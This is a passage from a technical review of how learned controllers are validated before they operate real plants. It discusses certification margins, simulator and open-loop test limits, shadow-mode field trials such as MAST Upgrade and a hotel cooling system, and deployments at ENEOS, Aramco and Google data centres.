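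A separate neural network, the certifier, then uses the search results to estimate the controller's risk on a scale from 0 to 1. To find out how far the certifier tends to underestimate, the researchers applied it to about 500 other controllers. They had already tested each of these on random scenarios from the expected operating conditions, and labelled it unsafe if it failed in more than 5 per cent of them. The certifier's underestimates on this group determine a safety margin. The rule for a new controller has three outcomes:

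| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Estimated risk plus margin is at most 0.05 | Approve |
| Estimated risk alone is above 0.05 | Reject |
| Anything in between | Abstain, and keep a conventional controller in command |

The researchers tested *DEPLOY-RL* on a company's simulator of a papermaking machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public benchmark that simulates a chemical plant. On average, 4.4 per cent of the controllers it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best of the 14 alternatives. It also reached a definite decision on 88.6 per cent of controllers, against 79.8 per cent for that alternative. When the researchers adjusted the methods to each decide on 85 per cent of controllers, the gap in unsafe approvals narrowed to 4.8 per cent against 7.2 per cent for the closest alternative. Removing the option to abstain had the largest effect, raising the share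 of unsafe approvals to 16.4 per cent.

The method also guarantees mathematically that the probability of approving an unsafe controller is at most 10 per cent. The guarantee requires the new controller and the 500 calibration controllers to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. In practice, the new controller has to come from the same source as the calibration controllers, which were trained with 18 combinations of settings, each repeated with different random seeds. An engineer breaks this assumption by training many controllers and submitting only the most impressive one, or by submitting a model from another supplier.

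Even when the assumption holds, the bound only limits the share of all controllers that are both approved and unsafe. If 8 per cent of the controllers in a pool were unsafe, a rule that approved all of them would still satisfy the bound. If a rule approved half the controllers in another pool, up to a fifth of those approved could be unsafe. The guarantee is also an average over many controllers, while a plant owner has to decide about one.

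A controller that counts as safe may still fail in 5 per cent of scenarios. The papermaking scenarios last eight hours, so this allows one failure every 160 hours on average, whereas level 1 allows one every 100,000 hours. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a failure in the papermaking tests may only mean paper that is too heavy or too damp. Even so, a controller could pass this test and be far less reliable than a safety function requires. *DEPLOY-RL* is meant as an additional check and states that it should not replace certification in regulated fields.

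### Driving on recorded and simulated roads

Self-driving research has compared many more models. An open-loop test replays a recorded drive, but the model's proposals do not affect it, as in shadow mode. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared open-loop and closed-loop tests on ordinary right-angle turns. The open-loop test was NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark that scores a four-second plan made from a recorded moment. Four leading models planned 86 to 95 per cent of the turns successfully. In three closed-loop simulators, the same models completed between 9 and 68 per cent, even though the pass rule was more lenient. Replays of the human drivers passed 88 to 100 per cent of the turns. Part of the gap arises because the car was already turning in about half of the open-loop examples, which made that test easy.

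The rest seems to come largely from small errors in the car's heading inside the junction. One model's plans strayed more than a metre from the human path in 2 to 3 per cent of frames when the car was in positions from the human's drive, and in 12 per cent when it was in positions the model had driven it to. The researchers then took turns that three models normally completed and rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. This made between a fifth and a third of the turns fail, depending on the model, but only when the rotation was towards one side. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. Correcting the plans by the car's heading error, typically less than 2 degrees, rescued about half of the failed turns. An error that small could easily go unnoticed in an average over a shadow log.

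Gao and colleagues took an open-source lane-keeping model that completed 19 per cent of turns in one simulator. Training on recorded drives raised this to 51 per cent, and DAgger, which trains the model on its own mistakes, raised it to 76 per cent. The improvement carried over to the other two simulators, but the model still failed about half the turns there.

### How well open-loop scores predict driving

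How well an open-loop test predicts closed-loop driving depends heavily on what the test measures. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for models tested both ways. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if the two tests rank the models in the same order, -1 if the order is reversed and 0 if there is no relation. The older open-loop measure, distance from the human driver's path, had a correlation of -0.36 with the closed-loop score across seven models. A useful distance measure should have a negative correlation, because a smaller distance is better, but with so few models this result could easily be chance. NAVSIM checks a plan for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, and its score had a correlation of 0.90 across eight models.

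The correlation of 0.90 appears to support shadow mode, but less strongly for an owner who cares mainly about accidents, because the closed-loop score rewards progress as well as safety. NAVSIM's measure of progress had a correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop score, and its measure of collisions only 0.45. The model with the best collision score came fifth of eight in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly.

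*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger sample of 83 planners, the programs that plan where the car goes. Scores from an ordinary open-loop test had a correlation of 0.83 with closed-loop scores. Adding a second stage raised the correlation to 0.89. In this stage, the planner makes a new plan from artificial views near where its first plan would have taken the car. Distance from the human path again had almost no correlation with closed-loop scores.

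A high correlation across a varied group of models does little to show which of several good ones is safe. The 83 planners included ten that followed a fixed pattern of motion, and almost any test would separate those from serious planners. The four models in Gao and colleagues' study all scored between 88.6 and 91.7 on the newer version of NAVSIM, but their closed-loop success ranged from 9 to 68 per cent. A plant owner deciding whether to promote a model is usually also comparing models with good scores, because those with bad scores will already have been dropped.

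For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer through a simulated town. Among the better half, the correlation between steering error and successful trips was only 0.39 in absolute value. Two networks had similar errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, usually because it mistimed a turn. The correlation rose to 0.77 when the test data included disturbed steering and views from cameras that pointed to the side. Those views resemble what a car sees after it has strayed. For a plant, the equivalent would be a log that includes large disturbances and recoveries.

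In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found a negative relation between open-loop and closed-loop scores. A simple network that predicted the human's path scored 86 out of 100 in open loop and about 50 in closed loop. A rule-based planner more than twenty years old scored 38 and 76. In one example, the old planner stayed on the road but took a different lane from the human driver, which gave it a very low open-loop score. The network followed the human's lane at first, then drifted off the road.

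*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a study from the self-driving company Waymo, found that open-loop results did predict driving well. The researchers trained models of one design with increasing amounts of computing power. As the models became better at predicting recorded motion, they also failed in fewer closed-loop scenarios, and both improvements followed similar curves. Earlier studies had compared models that differed in design, size and training method, any of which could disrupt the relation. The definition of failure may also have strengthened the relation in Waymo's study. A model failed if it collided or if it travelled much farther or less far than the human driver, so the closed-loop test partly measured imitation.

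Other studies of a single design disagree about whether open-loop and closed-loop results improve together as training data is added. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that both improved steadily with more data. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that they improved differently, and that adding data did not improve closed-loop driving indefinitely. Open-loop scores are probably most useful when the candidate is a larger or retrained version of a model that has already been used for control. They are weaker evidence for replacing a conventional controller with a neural network.

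### When the simulator is wrong

All of these closed-loop results depend on the simulator. In Gao and colleagues' tests, one model completed 68 per cent of turns in one simulator and 9 per cent in another. The developers of five of the models had used one of the three simulators for training or for their reported results. Those models completed an average of 64 per cent of turns in that simulator and 36 per cent in the other two. The simulators used different roads and different software to carry out the plans, so the gap doesn't reflect realism alone. But it shows that a good result in one simulator may not hold in another, let alone on a real road.

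A simulator can also favour a controller that shares its assumptions. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns of this in the simulator that Dauner and colleagues used, where the other cars can follow nearly the same rules as the rule-based planner. The effect was apparently small, since the planner scored 77 with such traffic and 76 when the other cars followed their recorded paths. The reactor study has a similar weakness because its expert plans with the same equations that define the simulated reactor. The expert's perfect record, and the near-perfect record of the networks that used its optimiser, may therefore not carry over to a real core. The test periods also came from the same random generator as the training periods, and the researchers did not test a change in the plant itself.

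In the *DEPLOY-RL* tests, averaged over both simulated processes, unsafe approvals rose from 4.4 per cent to 7.2 per cent when operating conditions differed by 10 per cent from those assumed in the calibration. At a 30 per cent difference they reached 19.4 per cent, and repeated recalibration reduced them only to 9.2 per cent. *DEPLOY-RL* therefore advises owners to check the simulator against the plant, keep recalibrating, and also run the candidate in shadow mode.

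The papermaking simulator was compared with held-out production records on the spread of each variable, how quickly each variable changed, and how the process responded to a sudden change in a command. The last comparison is the most useful for judging a new controller, because the other two can look right even if the simulator is wrong about states that the old controller never allowed.

Tests on physical machines reveal some of what simulators leave out. In *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (2026), a network trained to imitate a predictive controller swung a real pendulum upright much as it had in simulation, but its commands oscillated rapidly near the top. The researchers attributed this to sensor noise and errors in their model. The pendulum stayed up, but an industrial valve might wear out under such commands. In *Learning-based Approximate Model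 Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025), a network controlled a real wrench better than the existing speed controller but with a steady offset, probably also because of errors in the simulator. Neither controller exceeded the wrench's safety limit, but the load was moderate, so the test gives little evidence of how the network would behave near the limit.

### What hardware in the loop adds

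*Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers with Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation* (2026) tested a controller that keeps a car in its lane in the style of a particular driver. The controller ran on a real control computer and turned a real steering wheel, while the car and road were simulated. Each calculation took less than 27 microseconds of a 10-millisecond cycle, and none finished late.

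The steering wheel took about 130 milliseconds, or 13 control cycles, to follow a command, much longer than the computer took to respond. Timing the software alone would miss this delay. The simulated car still stayed close to its predicted path. Repeating the test with an ideal, simulated steering wheel showed that the real one had added little error. Most of the deviation from that path came from the simple car model used to design the controller, whose inaccuracy a more detailed simulation had already exposed.

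Hardware-in-the-loop tests vary widely in what they include. In *Safety Meets Speed* (2025), the only real hardware was a small computer of the kind a robot might carry. A desktop computer sent it the networks, the equations of motion and the test data, and it sent back the results. This kind of test can show whether a controller runs fast enough on its intended computer, but not how a motor or valve will respond. For an industrial candidate, the most informative version would include the plant's own control computer, its network and at least one real actuator. The reactor or distillation column would still be simulated, so any error in the simulation's equations would remain.

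## Field trials in which the model only watches

In shadow mode the candidate model takes its readings from the real plant, so a simulator's mistakes can't distort them. There is little published evidence from such trials. Two papers from 2026 describe shadow trials of learned controllers in detail, one on a fusion machine and one in a hotel. Tesla and European air traffic agencies have used shadow mode for years, but much of what they have published is plans, totals of miles or flights, and trials of conventional software. Very few teams publish the criteria a candidate must meet, and even fewer report failures.

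### A fusion machine and a hotel

MAST Upgrade, a fusion experiment in England, uses magnetic coils to hold hot plasma in place for about a second at a time. Its live controller uses matrices that engineers calculate before each run, or "shot", to convert desired changes in the plasma's shape into changes in the coil currents. The matrices become less accurate if the plasma doesn't develop as expected. Marshall, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*, tested a candidate that uses eight neural networks to recalculate the matrices during the shot.

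The hotel trial began on 19 September 2026. Every five minutes, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning proposes positions for the chilled-water valves of 104 cooling units, while the building's existing controllers still operate the valves. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) reported the first observations. A bad command would make a guest uncomfortable but would not injure anyone, so the trial is more useful as an example of method than as a precedent for dangerous machinery.

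| | MAST Upgrade | Hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three shots | Still running when the paper appeared in November |
| Live controller | Matrices calculated before the shot | Proportional-integral control |
| Candidate | Eight networks that recalculate the matrices | One network for all the units |
| Main measures | Match with the same networks run offline; update time | Direction of the response; extreme commands; response time; errors |
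| Pass criteria | No threshold stated | Thresholds for automatic promotion, and four-week criteria for a successor |
| Result | Near-perfect match; an update every 5 to 5.6 milliseconds | Mixed; effect on energy use unknown |

In the MAST Upgrade trial, Marshall and colleagues compared the candidate's logged commands with those that the same networks produced in their original Python software, not with the live controller's commands. The two sets matched almost exactly, with an R² above 0.99 (an R² of 1 is a perfect match). The purpose of the trial was to check that the team had transferred the networks to the control computer correctly, and the match shows that it had. The trial did not test whether the networks would control the plasma well, which the team had studied in simulations before giving them command.

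In the hotel, the network's commands generally moved in the right direction as rooms warmed and cooled, with a correlation of 0.55. But for a type of fan-coil unit absent from its training data, its commands swung between the extremes of the valve's range. Engineers can spot a fault like this in a shadow log without a plant model, because no reasonable controller would behave that way in an ordinary room.

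### What Tesla has said

Tesla announced in October 2016 that its Autopilot software would run in the background and record false alarms and missed dangers. According to Ubergizmo's *Tesla autopilot mode runs in shadow mode* (2016), the data would show whether Autopilot could have prevented a given accident, or caused one. Vice reported that the computer would compare each of the driver's actions with what it would have done itself. In a letter about a California testing programme, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla wrote that shadow mode gave it access to "billions of miles" of driving data. In the quoted passage, Tesla explains what it compares, but not what result would let a feature take control.

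The mileage, though impressive, is weak evidence of how safely the software would drive, because people were driving the cars. The data are more useful for features that only raise an alarm or brake in an emergency. In shadow mode the software never applies the brakes, so if it would have braked and the driver carried on safely without slowing, the event counts as a false alarm. It remains uncertain how to classify cases in which the driver also braked, and whether automatic braking would have prevented a crash that happened.

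Academic researchers have used shadow mode on cars for a narrower purpose. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) describes a learned policy that drove a real car, at up to 15 kilometres an hour in initial tests, while two reward models ran in shadow mode. These models had scored the policy's behaviour in training. The researchers used the models' live scores to check whether the estimated risk matched what happened on the road, and did not consider giving the models control.

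### Air traffic control

Shadow trials in air traffic control predate the current interest in machine learning, and none of those described here tested a machine-learned controller. Kelly, writing for FlightGlobal, described one at the Malmö control centre in Sweden, where a second team of controllers followed a live sector on their own equipment to test software that detects conflicts between aircraft. In another Swedish trial, twelve controllers spent three weeks monitoring live traffic at Ängelholm airport from a remote tower 100 kilometres away, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for modernising air traffic management. CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists a larger European demonstration that used specially equipped airliners and whose shadow systems had processed 20,000 flights by September 2020.

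Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, which runs most of the UK's air traffic control, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has the most ambitious plan for a trial of this kind. Karp and Iannotta, in *Aerospace America*, describe a live shadow trial planned for 2026. An AI agent would receive the same information as the controllers on duty and send instructions to simulated aircraft in a digital twin, a detailed computer model of the airspace. The researchers would compare its performance with the controllers'. Flight data would leave the operations room over a one-way link.

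This design partly fills the gap in an ordinary shadow log, because the simulated aircraft follow the agent's instructions. But once the agent turns an aircraft that the human controller left on course, the real aircraft's position no longer shows where the simulated one should be. From then on, the comparison depends on how well the twin predicts flight, including winds and how fast a pilot will choose to climb, so the results would be subject to the simulator's uncertainty even though the inputs are live.

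NATS has apparently not yet published a result from the live trial. Its March update, *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), reports two awards for the project but no trial data. The project has, however, reported that at an earlier stage its agents failed simulator versions of the radar exams that NATS sets for trainee controllers. In an interview for CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS explained that the team had shortened one agent's planning horizon so that it could respond in real time. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and teamwork.

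According to its *ARGOS Factsheet*, EUROCONTROL is developing a system at Maastricht called ARGOS that would propose solutions to controllers. It could eventually carry out some of them itself, for example at night. A slide in EUROCONTROL's *MUAC contrails prevention project* (2023) lists a shadow use of ARGOS to help aircraft avoid forming contrails. The factsheet contains no trial results. Two other European projects tested their software with controllers in simulators instead. ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025) involved 17 controllers and a simulated remote tower, and the exercise in ICM UW's *Trajectory prediction in air traffic control* used historical traffic.

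### Power grids and particle accelerators

Grid operators have so far been cautious about giving AI even an advisory role. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in transmission control rooms as "still in its infancy" and lists GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch operator TenneT, among the first in use. Britain's grid operator, NESO, surveyed software that relieves overloaded lines by changing how they connect at substations, and found that such products were still in test environments or gave limited support to control rooms.

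GridOptions searches for connections that would keep the next day's power flows within limits. It is an optimiser, not a learned model, and operators choose whether to use its plans. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe a first version that covered nine substations, ran the evening before and could take about an hour. They ran its plans through the simulator that TenneT already used for operations, compared them with plans that operators already knew, and report a significant improvement. This method would suit a shadow trial, although the tool they tested is far from a real-time loop.

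Published plans at particle accelerator laboratories also begin with models that only give advice. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes an assistant for a detector at CERN that would at first only make suggestions, which the team would check against the commands operators actually gave. Servan-Schreiber and Lacaze (2026), in *Industry Needs for ML in Safety Critical Systems*, draw on their company's work at the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss accelerator laboratory, and at nuclear fuel facilities. In their design, a simulator tests every proposed action before anyone sees it, and the model moves from advice to supervised and then autonomous operation as evidence accumulates. The abstract of their talk does not specify how much evidence each step requires.

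### Setting the pass criteria

A team has to set its criteria before the trial, or it may be tempted to choose thresholds that the candidate has already met. The table gives possible criteria for a candidate that would control a dangerous process.

| Measure | Possible criterion | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the live controller | No gap larger than the safety margin allows | Bad commands in states that the live controller avoids |
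| Limit violations predicted by a plant model | None under any model that fits the data | Errors that all the models share |
| Missed deadlines | None, with crashes and missing outputs counted as misses | Extra computing load after promotion |
| Inputs outside the operating domain | The system detects each one and would hand over control | Conditions that the domain's description left out |
| Rare events | An acceptable response to every event on a list | Events that nobody listed |

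Ali and colleagues set criteria in advance for a successor to their first network. Over four weeks, its valve positions must differ from the earlier network's by a median of at most 5 percentage points, and it must push the valve to the end of its range in less than 10 per cent of cycles. Its estimates of future reward must become more accurate, it must log no errors, and its larger disagreements with the live controller must be in the right direction at least as often as in the first week. They have not released interim results.

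Because these numbers are published, readers can criticise them. A median does not show how bad the worst half of the cycles are. A unit has 288 five-minute cycles a day, so the saturation limit would still allow more than two hours a day at an extreme. The distance criterion compares the successor with a network that has never controlled a building. On the fan-coil units where that earlier network swings between extremes, a close copy could fail the saturation test, and a sensible controller could fail the distance test because it behaves differently.

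A threshold for predicted violations is hard to interpret without the live controller's rate. The hotel system can promote a unit automatically after at least five hours in shadow if the predicted rate of violations is below 40 per cent, although a separate setting must also permit commands to reach the building. The violations mostly concern comfort. In one simulated comparison for a single unit, temperatures violated the comfort limits 57.4 per cent of the time under the existing control and 42.3 per cent under the network. Neither rate would be acceptable for a reactor's temperature limit, and the candidate would have to meet an absolute limit as well as match the live controller.

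*Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* describes replay tests in which the candidate's own internal model predicted what its action would have done. A controller whose internal model of the plant is wrong can pass such a test. The statistics section described a weak candidate, u = -0.05x, under which the small plant's error grows by 5 per cent a cycle. If that candidate's internal model had the error shown in the second row of that section's table, it would predict that the plant's error shrinks by 6 per cent a cycle. Analysts should therefore use a separate plant model and run it for many cycles.

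Deadlines are easier to judge. The hotel network took at most 188 milliseconds in the reported measurements, or 0.06 per cent of its five-minute cycle. At MAST Upgrade, the fast part of the controller runs every 0.1 milliseconds and uses the latest available matrix. An update time of 5.6 milliseconds therefore does not delay each command, but up to about 56 commands rely on the same matrix. The right limit on update time depends on how much the plasma can change in that time, and Marshall and colleagues do not give one.

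### When a disagreement may be an improvement

A candidate model that always agreed with the live controller would be no better, except perhaps faster to compute. Disagreements can be improvements or mistakes, and counting them doesn't distinguish the two, so analysts need another way to decide which command was better.

Ali and colleagues check the direction of each departure of at least 5 percentage points. If a room is too warm, for example, opening the chilled-water valve further than the live controller did counts as right. The check is easy to run and needs no plant model, but an unstable controller can pass it. In the small plant, a candidate that sends u = -2.2x always makes a larger correction than the live controller, which sends u = -0.6x, so every departure points the right way. If the candidate controlled the plant, it would overshoot zero and make the error 10 per cent larger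 at each cycle. The check would also miss the weak candidate, because its departures point the wrong way but never exceed 3 per cent of the actuator's range in the shadow trial, which is below the cut-off.

Expert reviewers can assess a whole sequence of decisions. In an early Bluebird trial, an agent directed historical traffic over London between 20,000 and 30,000 feet while human controllers handled the layer above and then commented on the agent's work. Karp and Iannotta report that the controllers also found mistakes in the digital twin, such as a sector with the wrong shape. Reviewers who know the job can therefore show when a disagreement came from the test rather than the candidate model.

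The project later made its reviews more formal. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) bases the assessment on NATS's basic course for trainees. In January and August 2025, assessors watched three 30-minute runs by each agent, and a separate assessor moderated the results. Between the two rounds, one rules-based agent went from unsatisfactory in all four competencies to satisfactory in three, according to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026). The exam gives reviewers a standard that they did not invent for the agent. But 90 minutes is too short to measure how often an agent makes a rare mistake, and an examiner used to human habits may mark down a good but unfamiliar plan. In a plant, reviewers could judge pairs of commands without knowing which controller proposed each one.

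The CERN proposal would compare the assistant's suggestions with the operators' logged commands. If operators can see the suggestions, they may follow them, and agreement would then partly measure their trust in the assistant. Hiding the suggestions during a trial period would avoid this.

When a candidate model makes predictions, later outcomes can settle its disagreements with the existing process. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a year-long example from social services. In September 2022, researchers used a model to list 100 people at risk of becoming homeless, while the existing process continued to decide who received help with rent. The list had little overlap with the people that process helped. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. The model had therefore found people in need whom the existing process missed, but the list could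 not show whether rental assistance would have kept them housed. The researchers planned a randomised trial to test this.

A controller reaches the same limit sooner because its purpose is to change the outcome. Ali and colleagues replayed sixty days of hotel data and concluded that only a pilot with the network in control could show whether it outperformed the existing control. They plan to compare the two on alternate days. They estimate that measuring a 10 per cent energy saving to within half its value, at 68 per cent confidence, would take about four weeks, and that a 5 per cent saving would take about four months.

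### Testing the case for shadow mode

Engineers value shadow mode because it exposes the candidate model to real sensors, timing and disturbances without letting it control anything. The trials best support the claim about sensors. In the hotel, the historical data had shown the fan-coil units as always on, but their fans were off in 23 per cent of live cycles. The energy meter was broken, so the team could not calculate the effect on energy use. At MAST Upgrade, replays of old shots had applied one calibration to every sensor channel, although each real channel has its own, and the resulting offsets built up in the replayed commands. In the shadow shots, which ran on the production hardware, the commands matched almost perfectly.

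The evidence on timing is less clear. In the software experiment described in *Governed Capability Evolution*, one type of fault appeared only under live timing. Neither field trial revealed anything comparable. The update times at MAST Upgrade were the same as in the replays, and the hotel network had minutes to spare. A simulator exam run in real time showed that the Bluebird agent lacked processing power. A shadow trial may therefore be most useful for finding timing faults when earlier tests did not use the plant's own hardware and workload.

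A shadow-mode trial includes only the disturbances that happen to occur in the plant while it runs, and the live controller corrects them. A trial of three shots can include very few unexpected disturbances, and one that starts in September can't include a summer until the following year.

The candidate network had no authority in the hotel. Ali and colleagues verified two independent blocks on its commands and found no record of a command that came from it. Their tests had also caught a mismatch in which 78 of the 104 units showed the network as active although the software was still withholding its commands. It would be dangerous if commands got through while the display showed the network as inactive, and an operator who looked only at the display could not tell whether commands were being blocked. Checking the log of commands that reached the actuators is safer than relying on a mode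 setting.

### How long to watch

Hours are a poor measure of how thorough a shadow trial is. The hotel's five-hour minimum for automatic promotion amounts to 60 decisions per unit and could pass in one afternoon, without a night or a change of weather. Four weeks would produce about 840,000 decisions across the 104 units, but all would come from one part of the year and many would be nearly identical. At Ängelholm, by contrast, three weeks covered daylight, dawn, darkness, clear weather and low visibility, and for an airport tower that range of conditions matters more than the number of hours.

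Even a full year of data may not represent the next year. Ali and colleagues found that a second hotel used 26 per cent more energy in December 2025 than a year earlier, after allowing for the heat and humidity of the air. A trial may also observe less than its length suggests. The European demonstration with equipped airliners ran from April 2019, but the pandemic cut its flights almost to zero in March 2020, and they returned gradually from June.

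A better plan starts with a list of the conditions that the candidate must meet. Besides the start-ups, shutdowns and feedstock changes already mentioned, it might include each season, a period of manual control and the common sensor faults. Engineers can schedule the trial around planned events. For unplanned ones, they can calculate the chance of seeing at least one. If an event happens at random every M months on average, the chance that it occurs during a trial of T months is

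1 - e^(-T/M)

| Average time between events | 4-week trial | 6-month trial | 1-year trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 98% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 2 months | 37% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 year | 7% | 39% | 63% |
| 5 years | 2% | 10% | 18% |

The team has to watch for three times the average interval between events to be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one. If there are ten independent types of fault, and each occurs every two months on average, a six-month trial has only a 60 per cent chance of including all ten. Even if the model responded well to one fault of each type, that would be weak evidence that it is reliable.

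Because a shadow model's outputs don't control the plant, engineers can run a second copy of the candidate and corrupt its readings, for example by freezing a temperature or delaying a message, while the plant runs normally. This tests how the candidate reacts to a faulty sensor without waiting five years or more for a rare fault to occur. The test can't show how the plant would respond to the candidate after a real failure, such as a stuck valve, so those cases still need a simulator.

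The trial should also run long enough to observe the outcomes the model predicts. The homelessness model predicted what would happen within 12 months, so a shorter trial could not have fully tested it. In a chemical plant, the delay might be the time a laboratory takes to analyse a product or the time deposits take to build up in a heat exchanger.

If a model is retrained during a trial, the trial's record covers more than one version of it. The hotel's first network is frozen, but its successor retrains every night and can replace itself with the new version after automatic tests. A four-week record could therefore cover as many as 28 versions, and the version eventually given control might have run in shadow mode for only a day.

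## Plants where a learned controller was given command

Some companies and laboratories have let a learned controller operate real equipment. The most detailed industrial account is of a distillation column in Japan. Elsewhere, learned controllers have run cooling systems and controlled the plasma in fusion machines, with control cycles ranging from five minutes to a fraction of a millisecond. Most of the industrial reports come from companies that own the equipment or sell the software, so they are better evidence of what the companies did than of how well it worked.

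### Two valves at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at a plant in Yokkaichi that belonged to JSR until April 2022. A distillation column there separates the butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid in the column has to stay near a fixed level, because fluctuations can spoil the product. Waste heat from other processes supplies part of the column's heat, and steam supplies the rest. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* explains that the waste heat supply varies and that rain and temperature changes also affect the column.

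Neither PID nor the plant's more advanced control software could manage this, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. That figure comes from Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a report of a 2026 conference talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. The automation company Yokogawa, which supplied the learned controller, held the conference and sponsored the article. Nearly all other public information about the project also comes from Yokogawa or the plant's owner.

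The controller uses factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers had already tried it on a simulated chemical plant and on a training rig in which water flows between three tanks while a device randomly disturbs the flow. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute says the algorithm learns to handle many sensors and valves in a limited number of trials.

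The Yokkaichi project began in August 2020. Engineers built a simulator of the column from design information and plant data, and the algorithm learned by trial and error in the simulator. They then used past operating data to check whether the model's control was stable and what it did when problems had occurred. If they could not explain its behaviour, or the energy saving was unclear, they went back to training.

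For the next six months, operators read the valve settings that the model proposed and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. This was advisory mode, not shadow mode, because the accepted settings reached the valves. One of the team's checks on real-time data was whether the product met its specification. In a pure shadow trial, that check would have measured only the operators' performance.

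Neither company has published how many proposals the operators rejected, or why. If they rejected only one in 50, a controller acting every 15 minutes without operator approval would carry out about two commands a day that the operators would have stopped. Some of the rejected commands might have been good, but without a count outsiders can't judge how large a step the move to closed-loop operation was.

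Closed-loop operation began on 17 January 2022. In Sakura's words, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits restricted what the model could do, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active and would respond to a dangerous condition whichever controller had caused it. Operators could stop the model and return to normal control at any time.

The model ran the two valves for 35 days, or 840 hours, without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. As explained in the statistics section, this record can't rule out an average of one dangerous failure every 12 days. The record also depended on people deciding not to intervene. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production staff recalls operators phoning several times to ask if they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had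 not thought of.

### Four years of routine use

After a maintenance shutdown, the controller went back into service and ran for most of a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. A footnote limits this figure to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so it does not apply to the whole plant. Differences in weather, feedstock or waste heat could also account for part of the saving, because the comparison is with past operation.

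By 2026 the controller had been in use for more than four years, including regular shutdowns, without problems that Sakura attributed to the model. This is much stronger evidence than the original 35 days (840 hours), but it does not all come from one version of the model. In the interview, the production staff describe a new, more stable model that started in April 2022, after the shutdown. The 2023 press release calls the model robust because "the same AI control model" could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. If both accounts refer to the same shutdown, they are hard to reconcile. If the interview is right, the original 840 hours belong to a model that is no longer in service.

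The staff also described plans for another model, which they hoped would hold the level within about 2 per cent of its target instead of 5. If it failed, they would return to the current one.

Yokogawa (2025) announced that it had since used FKDPP on a larger process, with several coordinated agents directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant uses a liquid called amine to strip carbon dioxide and poisonous hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. After training the agents on a simulator and checking their reliability, the companies extended the agents' control in three phases. They connected the agents to the existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply.

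In initial results at Fadhili, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 per cent, electricity use fell by about 5 per cent, and there were fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way when the announcement appeared. The announcement shows that Aramco was willing to give the agents command, but it does not give the number of operating hours or explain the baseline, so readers can infer little from it about how often the agents fail.

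### Google's data centres

Google also started with a system that only gave advice, which operators vetted and carried out themselves. Evans and Gao (2016) announced the project's best-known result at this stage, in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. The operators learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but found that its recommendations took too much effort to implement. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, write that this led to direct control. Google therefore gave the system command partly to save labour, and Gamble and Gao do not describe a reliability target that it first had to meet.

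Under direct control, a cloud-based system collected readings from thousands of sensors in the data centre every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how possible combinations of commands would affect energy use, and the system chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met its safety constraints. It discarded commands if it had low confidence in its predictions. The data centre's local control system checked the chosen commands against its own constraints before carrying them out.

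This second check did not rely on the cloud system applying its own constraints correctly. If the AI still broke a constraint, the system automatically switched to a neutral state, gradually to avoid sudden changes. Conventional rules served as the fallback controller, and operators could take over at any time. Google also deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range, giving up some energy savings for safety.

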